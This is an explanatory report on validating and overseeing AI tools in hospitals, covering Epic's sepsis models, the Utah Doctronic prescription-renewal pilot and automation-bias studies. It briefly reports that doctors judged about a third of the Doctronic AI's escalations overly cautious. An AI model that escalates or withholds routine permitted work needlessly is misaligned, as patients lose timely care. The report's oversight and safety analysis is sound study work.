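A change of file format alone made the Toronto kidney model useless, and moving a tool to another hospital can change much more. Site-specific validation means testing a tool on the data, equipment and workflow of the place where it will run, usually with data from a silent trial. Most of the evidence for site-specific validation comes from software that predicts sepsis, a sometimes fatal reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs.

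### Why the same software performs differently

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients. A high white cell count is a useful warning in someone who was healthy last week, but it is less informative in a patient whose cancer or treatment already disturbs the blood. The usefulness of a variable can differ even between services in one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain part of that gap, since an association is harder to detect in a smaller group. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine services.

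Equipment and staffing determine which data reach the tool, and when. A ward that measures blood pressure every hour gives the tool more data than one that measures it every four hours. A laboratory with few night staff returns results more slowly at night, which delays any tool that depends on them.

A model can pick up doctors' suspicions from the tests they order. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, suspects that one common sepsis model does this unintentionally. Such a model would be less reliable at a hospital where doctors order tests differently. For example, a blood culture order is a weaker sign of sepsis where doctors order one for nearly everyone with a fever than where they reserve it for the sickest patients.

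### How rarity changes what an alarm means

Even a tool with identical accuracy at two sites can produce very different alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *q* the share of patients who have the condition, then the share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

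*s* × *q* / (*s* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)).

In a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 90 of the 100 cases among 1,000 patients. It also wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so 90 of its 135 alarms, or about 67%, are right. Where only 1% of patients have the condition, the same tool flags 9 of the 10 cases among 1,000 patients and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990, so about 15% of its alarms are right.

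For a response tool, this difference can determine whether automatic action is justified. Under the rule *p* > *D* / *M*, an average alarm at the first hospital justifies a response that does up to two-thirds as much harm as it would prevent, while at the second the limit is about 15%. Infections on a computer network are usually rarer still. If one device in 10,000 is infected, fewer than one in 500 of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

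### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes the record system of the same name, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

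Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The two sides differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

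Lyons and colleagues later studied why the Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, because hospitals that treat more cancer also tend to treat more patients with other serious illnesses.

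*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external tests. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled the published tests of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies had examined its first-generation models.

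### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the sites fairly, the study set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

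| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

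The new version beat the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the new version's results still varied by site, and a hospital could not have predicted its own from another's. A smaller share of alarms was correct at Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis at Michigan and only 4% at MetroHealth. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

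Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model probably detects sepsis that began before admission more easily than sepsis that develops in hospital, and Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, with more complex patients. The results also depend on how missing blood counts were handled. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The alarm caught 60% of the rest, so it gave usable warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

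Validation of a tool that acts repeatedly also needs to count every alarm. The figures in the table count each patient once. When the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold as an alarm, only 2% to 4% of alarms were followed by sepsis within four hours. Suppressing repeat alarms for eight hours substantially reduced their number, but they remained inaccurate. Staff can quickly dismiss a repeated alarm, but a tool that ordered a drug each time would be wrong on nearly every order.

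The study cannot show how an unadjusted copy of the model would have done, because every site had adjusted it. The model was also live, and its alarms may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Some alarms may therefore have been counted as correct because of the care they prompted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study was not designed to test whether the alarms improved survival.

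### A local test for a clinical tool

A hospital should first test the tool on its own recent patients, none of whom the developer used for training. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example from nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The researchers trained the revised Epic model on local patients from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. They also read 35 randomly chosen records to check that their database queries identified sepsis correctly.

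The hospital must choose its definition of a true case before it sees any results, because otherwise someone could pick the definition that gives the best figure. With the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for US quality reporting, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

Subgroup results should cover wards and routes of admission as well as age, sex and ethnicity. Under the research definition, the AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily give them low scores, which raised the overall AUROC. A hospital that wants a tool for its wards should therefore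 evaluate it on ward patients.

Some patients belong to no subgroup on which the tool was tested. Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician and an executive at the American Medical Association, was treating a six-month-old with a common lung virus who needed only oxygen and a few days in hospital. A newly installed tool showed an 85% risk of death. *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* (Henry, 2025) reports that nobody had tested the tool on children and that the hospital had forgotten to restrict it to adults. Lozovatsky knew at once that the number was wrong. An autonomous response tool could have acted on it before any doctor looked, so its operating limits should stop it from acting on any patient who is outside the tested population or whose age is missing from the record.

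The hospital should also check calibration, since many risk scores look like percentages but are not. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9. At that threshold, the model detected 82% of cases, and about one alarm in nine was correct. A tool that weighs the probability of harm against the downsides of acting will make poor decisions if it treats a raw score as a probability. The hospital should first convert scores to event rates among its own patients, then set a separate threshold for each action based on that action's downsides.

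An integration test checks the connections between the tool and the systems around it. Staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each input the model expected to its local equivalent. An error in that matching can be hard to see, because the model will still produce a score if, for example, one laboratory reports a value in different units. To find such errors, engineers can enter invented patients with known values, follow each value to the model and compare the result with the expected one. A test with an invented infant would also have exposed the mortality tool's missing age limit. For a tool that acts, engineers should also follow each command to a spare pump or a test account and confirm that the right device received the right instruction only once.

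Failure drills test what happens when part of the system fails. Engineers can cut the laboratory feed, delay it by two hours, send an impossible blood pressure or shut the tool down in the middle of a command. The tool should stop acting and alert someone. The hospital should time how long staff take to notice the failure, and staff should then carry on by hand. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises hospitals to ask vendors about known failure modes, which make a sensible first list of drills.

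### A local test for a network or building tool

Published guidance is less useful for healthcare-adjacent tools. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, 2025) covers both administrative and clinical software, but its examples are tasks such as billing and scheduling, not network security or ventilation. The principle of validating on site still applies, and local facts matter even more, because a network tool's worst errors come from missing information about what a device is doing.

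| What to establish | How to check it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A complete device inventory | Compare the official list with several weeks of network traffic, then visit a random sample of devices | The tool treats an unlisted pump as an unknown intruder |
| Which devices are attached to patients | Compare the tool's answer with what nurses see on a ward round, by day and by night | The tool disconnects a device in use |
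| Maintenance windows | Collect schedules for backups, updates, security scans and suppliers' remote visits | The tool mistakes planned work for an attack |
| Manual fallback | Have the staff on duty restore a device without the tool | Nobody can undo an action at three in the morning |

Even a small error rate in a device inventory can be dangerous. If a hospital has 5,000 devices and its list is 98% correct, 100 entries are wrong, and the errors are likely to cluster among borrowed, mobile and newly delivered equipment. Whether a device is attached to a patient is harder to record because it changes from hour to hour. Some devices report whether they are running, and for others the hospital can use bed records as a rough guide. Where neither source is reliable, the safe rule is to treat every device of that type as attached.

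The test period should include at least one full cycle of routine maintenance. A month of traffic will contain the weekly backup but may miss a quarterly security scan. Ventilation changes with the seasons, so a tool tested in April will have no data on how the building behaves in a heatwave. Engineers can simulate conditions that do not arise during the test, such as by running a harmless program that imitates malware spreading between spare machines.

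A fallback must not depend on the system that has failed. If the tool disconnects the wrong part of the network, a technician may be unable to log in remotely and have to reverse the change in person, just as technicians had to visit crashed computers one by one after the CrowdStrike update. A ventilation test would check whether an engineer can keep the air pressure in an operating theatre at a safe level by setting the fans by hand.

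### How many hospitals test locally

Many hospitals do some local testing, at least of predictive software. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey for *Health Affairs* and found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

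More recent figures show more testing. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated its accuracy in 2024 and 74% checked for bias. Those totals include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals checking all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 45% to 56.9% for bias.

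Hospitals reported these results themselves, and about half of those invited did not reply. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated accuracy. A "yes" could mean a six-month silent trial or an afternoon's check in a spreadsheet. The questions concerned models linked to patient records, so the answers don't cover testing of network or building tools.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, advise hospitals to ask how a vendor tested its tool and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital. They also recommend tests on local data and more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no sample sizes or pass marks, and other documents do not supply them. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026)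 reviewed 46 frameworks and judged only 11.4% to be methodologically rigorous. Only 15.9% covered clinical measures such as predictive values or calibration, the measures most likely to change from site to site.

### Testing again after something changes

A validation result describes one version of the tool in one period. Drift can make the result out of date even if the software does not change, for example when a hospital opens a cancer unit, replaces its laboratory analysers or teaches nurses a new way to chart. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week and detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

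Measuring a tool's performance over the years is difficult. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 publications that described specific monitoring methods, but only nine covered methods that had been tested or used in clinics. One difficulty is that a useful tool can appear to get worse, because warnings that help staff prevent a patient's collapse look like false alarms in the records. Automatic action adds to this problem. When a tool disconnects an infected computer early, the attack it prevented leaves little trace, so the action may look unnecessary unless an analyst inspects the computer.

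Hospitals can also monitor the tool's inputs and outputs without knowing the correct answers. They might find that the share of missing blood results has doubled, or that the tool is proposing three times as many disconnections as last month. Andersen and colleagues caution that the relation between such changes and actual performance is highly unpredictable. The changes are still good reasons to investigate, and if the tool acts alone, they may also be good reasons to suspend its authority until someone has investigated.

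The share of alarms that are correct falls as the condition becomes rarer. Some monitoring schemes divide this share by the proportion of patients who have the condition, which only partly corrects for the effect. For the tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the corrected figure is 6.7 where 10% of patients have the condition and about 15 where 1% do, although the tool is equally accurate in both places. Tracking sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem, provided the hospital also checks some of the cases the tool did not flag.

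Software updates call for a new test even when nothing else has changed. The Michigan researchers studied alarms at a score of 6 with the first Epic model. With the second, a score of 14 caught 60% of cases at the same hospital. A hospital that installed the new version but kept the old threshold would have changed its alarm rate unintentionally. It is safer to run the new version silently beside the old one and examine the cases on which they disagree. Replaying a fixed set of past local cases through every new version can catch gross errors within hours.

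A hospital can check an updated tool only if it knows about the update. Many tools run on the vendor's own computers, and the vendor can replace a model overnight. The Joint Commission and the coalition recommend setting up a clear channel for vendors to report changes that might require an unplanned check, and settling responsibility for monitoring in the purchase contract. For a response tool, the contract should also let the hospital refuse or delay an update. Device law restricts some changes by makers, but an updated tool can comply with the law and still fail at a particular site.

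### The cost for small hospitals

A hospital with 25 beds and two computer technicians cannot do everything described here. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to test locally, and they warned of a growing digital divide. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluate less. Adoption follows a similar pattern, with 86% of hospitals in larger groups using predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the gap had not closed by 2025, when group membership was among the strongest predictors of AI use. A strict testing rule could widen the gap further, and might also keep sepsis models out of the less specialised hospitals where they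 may work best, based on evidence from Lyons and colleagues.

Small hospitals also have few cases, so money alone would not solve the problem. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. If a tool caught 80% of those, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. For one hospital with half as many cases, it would be about 11 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

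A shared testing service is the most promising solution to that problem. Twenty such hospitals could pool about 1,000 cases, which would reduce the margin to 2 or 3 points and require one team of statisticians instead of twenty. The pooled average could still hide one hospital where the tool fails, so the service would have to compare each site with the rest and investigate any whose results stood out.

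Another proposal is to put the duty on the maker, which has the staff and can spread the cost over all its customers. The joint guidance already mentions vendor monitoring as an option, and Epic builds local adjustment into its current sepsis model. But a small hospital has little power to demand such help, so the duty would probably have to come from regulators or large purchasing groups. Makers also benefit from good results, and in the Northwell analysis, independent tests of Epic's tools gave consistently lower averages than the company's own figures. A maker could reasonably do the work and pay for it if someone else chose the cases and checked the answers.

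Under either arrangement, only the hospital can find out which pumps are at a bedside tonight and whether the night porter knows how to reset a fan. These checks require staff time and simple record-keeping more than statistical expertise. A hospital that cannot do them should not let the tool act on any device attached to a patient, but it could still use the tool on printers and office computers.

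## Human approval before each action

Once a tool has passed its silent trial and its local tests, the hospital can let it act if a person approves each action first. In this approval mode, the hospital can see what real actions do, while a person can still stop a bad one. The safeguard works only if that person notices when a proposed action is wrong.

### From request to action

An approval request should give the reviewer enough information to disagree with it. For the network tool, the request should include the proposed action, the device's name and location, the traffic that looked suspicious, and the tool's confidence score. It should also list relevant facts missing from the tool's data, such as whether a pump is at a bedside. A message that reads only "Disconnect device 4471? Confidence 94%" gives the analyst no evidence to check.

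Who should review a request depends on which fact is in doubt. A request to disconnect a pump should go to both a security analyst and a nurse on the ward, while the analyst alone can decide whether to disconnect a printer.

Requests also go out of date. If the tool sends a request at 02:00 and the analyst approves it at 02:40, a nurse may have connected the pump to a patient in the meantime. Each request should expire after a set time, and the tool should check its readings again just before it acts.

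If nobody answers an approval request, the tool can drop it, pass it to someone else or go ahead with the action. If the tool goes ahead, the human has only a veto, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and a form of automatic action. Dropping the request can also be unsafe, because an infection may spread or a patient may run out of medicine. A sensible default is to pass the request to a second person and, if that person doesn't answer, only raise an alarm.

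A reviewer may refuse a proposal because it is wrong, because the timing is bad or because they need more information. The log should record which reason applied, so that the hospital doesn't count a request for a blood test as an error by the tool. It should also record who decided, how long they took and what turned out to be true.

As in a silent trial, the tool should not have the password for the network switches. A separate program can hold the password and release one command for each approval. *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), recommends judging an agent's risk by everything it could do if its controls failed. By that measure, a tool that holds the password and waits for permission is nearly as risky as one that acts without approval.

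### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose the tool makes 200 requests a day and a careful review of each takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take ten staff hours a day.

If all 200 arrive within a ten-hour shift, one reviewer has just enough time on paper. In practice requests arrive in bursts. When arrivals and review times vary at random, the average wait before a review begins is

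*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With *t* at three minutes, the wait is 3 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time and 27 minutes for one who is busy 90% of the time. At 100% the queue grows without limit. A reviewer who falls behind can catch up only by spending less time on each request.

Reviewing actions afterwards takes the same ten hours, but nobody has to wait and staff can do the work in quiet periods. The drawback is that reviewers catch mistakes only after the tool has acted. This may be acceptable for a 90-day prescription, since a doctor who spots a mistake the next morning can phone the patient after a tablet or two, but the next morning is too late for a nurse to learn that the tool disconnected a pump.

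A hospital can also have people review only the cases the tool flags as uncertain. An AI prescription tool in Utah escalated 28% of requests to a doctor. At that rate, 56 of the 200 requests would reach a person, which takes 2.8 hours at three minutes each. But uncertain cases are usually harder, and at ten minutes each they would take 9.3 hours. Checking a tenth of the other 144 at three minutes each would bring the total back to ten hours.

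More seriously, escalation never sends reviewers the mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. Random checks find some of them. If 10 of 1,000 automatic renewals in a month are wrong, reviewers who check 5% have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. Checking 10% raises the chance to about 65%. These checks can reveal a recurring fault, but they protect few individual patients.

### The Utah prescription pilot

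In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic, the US company that supplies the system, runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah's AI policy office can waive state rules for a limited trial, but not federal law.

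A patient first proves their identity online and photographs the label of their medicine. The system compares the label with a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. It can propose a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it cannot start a drug or change the treatment. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

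Press reports disagree about how much doctors check. Fortune (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and then a random 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* places the 10% sample in the second phase. Neither version matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Its terms are these:

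| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Automatic action, all checked |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Automatic action, sampled |

The drug list has at least nine categories, so Fortune's version would have required at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Under the agreement, 250 patients cover about 190 drugs, so a rarely used drug could reach phase two before a doctor has reviewed any renewals of it. The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't say what results would count as passing. State officials later added that the pilot must show consistent safety before it moves on.

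The list covers common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Despite the last exclusion, the list includes chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug for which the memorandum proposes a compulsory blood test.

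The memorandum, dated 6 May, also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners and steroids. Patients renewing a blood thinner would answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The system would no longer be able to renew short, tapering courses of steroids by itself. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that one drug has been removed from the list but does not name it. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns in public comments. Experts can evidently find faults in a tool's operating limits by reading them, so a hospital should ask its own pharmacists to review them before launch.

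### The demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a new judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgement patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

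The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It also says that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it invites the board to review the data with state officials.

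That reply covers only phase one, and it depends on the doctors' review being thorough. The board's argument also has a gap, because it depends on patients normally getting a careful reassessment. The state's memorandum points out that in ordinary clinics, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests. National data on how closely clinicians check each renewal are limited, so neither side could show how the pilot compares with current care.

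### What the first results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and in the end at least one doctor had found 97% of all the proposals appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

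Out of 100 requests, then, the AI proposed 72 renewals. The first doctor accepted about 66, a second doctor accepted four more, and neither accepted the other two. The doctors considered about nine of the 28 escalations unnecessary.

The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor saw only the proposals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the score but never lower it, and it could not catch a renewal that the first doctor had wrongly accepted. Both doctors also relied on what the AI had gathered. If it had failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the record could still have looked complete. The state's memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their full health records, but not requiring it.

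According to the state's presentation, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but doctors' opinions are an inconsistent standard. When the first doctor questioned the AI, the second sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to look for clinically significant problems that the AI missed, which agreement with one doctor does not measure.

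After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office considered them unlikely to hurt ordinary users. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

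Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. In March, a critique in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), warned that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since published summaries and begun an independent evaluation. To fill the gap in the first results, the evaluators would need to recheck a random sample of accepted renewals as well as the disputed ones.

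Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state has said it is in no hurry for that change, which would also make the published agreement rates out of date, since they apply to the more cautious version.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term began at signing, more than two months before the launch, and ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, and the waiver lapses if it isn't extended.

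### Experiments with planted errors

Utah's figures cannot show how many wrong proposals the doctors caught, because nobody knew in advance which proposals were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

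An approval request that displays the AI tool's reasons may still mislead its reader. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss.

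Language models can have the same effect even on doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and it tested diagnosis of invented patients rather than approval of actions on real ones.

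Errors were also far more common in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate in a live tool. Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The task was artificial, but a reviewer whose tool is right 99% of the time is in a similar position. As the tool improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

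### Alerts and permissions in daily use

Hospitals have decades of experience with computer warnings that prompt doctors to reconsider. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined outpatient alerts and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. The other half suggests that people who see many poor warnings learn to dismiss good ones.

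Users habitually dismiss drug alerts, but in approval mode the habit is to accept what the computer proposes. That habit can become strong, as it has among programmers who use AI agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command or change a file.

A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They still seem to have been paying attention, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This may be reasonable in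 software, where a programmer can undo most mistakes, and a hospital could do the same for its printers, but not for its pumps.

Acceptance rates can make a careless reviewer look better than a careful one. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer who refuses four of them accepts 96%, while a careless one who refuses only one accepts 99%. A manager who sees only those percentages might conclude that the tool performs better on the careless reviewer's shift.

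### Making approval a real check

Burugupalli and colleagues recommend validating human review as part of the workflow instead of assuming that it works. The most direct method, which the experimenters used, is to insert wrong proposals among the real ones and have a separate program block any that the reviewer accepts. Airports already do this when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A hospital could plant 20 wrong proposals a month. A reviewer who catches 18 probably has a true detection rate between 70% and nearly 100%, which is imprecise but far more informative than an acceptance rate. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, and the planted errors should resemble mistakes that the tool makes.

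Another safeguard is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the tool's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their decision first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, so the method makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Because the method takes longer, a hospital might use it for a random tenth of requests. The results would show how often people reach the tool's conclusion without its influence, which Utah's agreement rates do not measure.

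Workload caps have a precedent in US laboratories. Federal rules limit a technician who screens cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, and require the laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the slides the technician reads as normal. The same approach would suit approval mode, with a second reviewer rechecking a sample of accepted proposals. The right cap for approving AI proposals is unknown, and the laboratory limit is only a starting point. A hospital could find its own cap by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a shift.

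A cap without enough staff creates a backlog, so it's often better to reduce the number of requests. If 150 of the 200 daily requests concern printers and office computers, the hospital can let the tool handle those without approval. Reviewing the other 50 would take two and a half hours at three minutes each, or just over four hours at five minutes each.

The case for reviewers independent of the vendor rests more on incentives than on experiments. Doctronic's doctors work for a company that gains when the pilot advances. Utah's licensing division also agreed not to discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber, although injured patients can still sue. This doesn't show that the doctors review carelessly, but a hospital or regulator that relies on their approval should choose the planted errors itself and pay someone to recheck a sample of the accepted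 cases.

If reviewers miss most of the planted errors even with a lighter workload, the hospital should treat the tool as one that already acts alone. Its operating limits must be tight enough to be safe without the reviewer.

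## Automatic action within limits, with people notified

In bounded automatic action, nobody reviews a proposal before the tool carries it out. The operating limits have to prevent the worst mistakes, and staff have to notice and reverse the rest. Insulin pump makers and Google engineers have brought machines to this stage.

### Building the operating limits

The limits start with a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because it lets the tool do anything that nobody thought to forbid. The network tool's list might allow it to block one kind of traffic, restrict a device to a few named addresses, or disconnect the device. The tool could not delete a file or change a site-wide firewall rule, even if that would stop an attack.

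A separate list names the devices that the tool may never act on, whatever its confidence level. It should include pumps in use, ventilators, and the systems staff need to reverse the tool's actions. A device missing from the hospital's inventory should stay on the list until someone identifies it.

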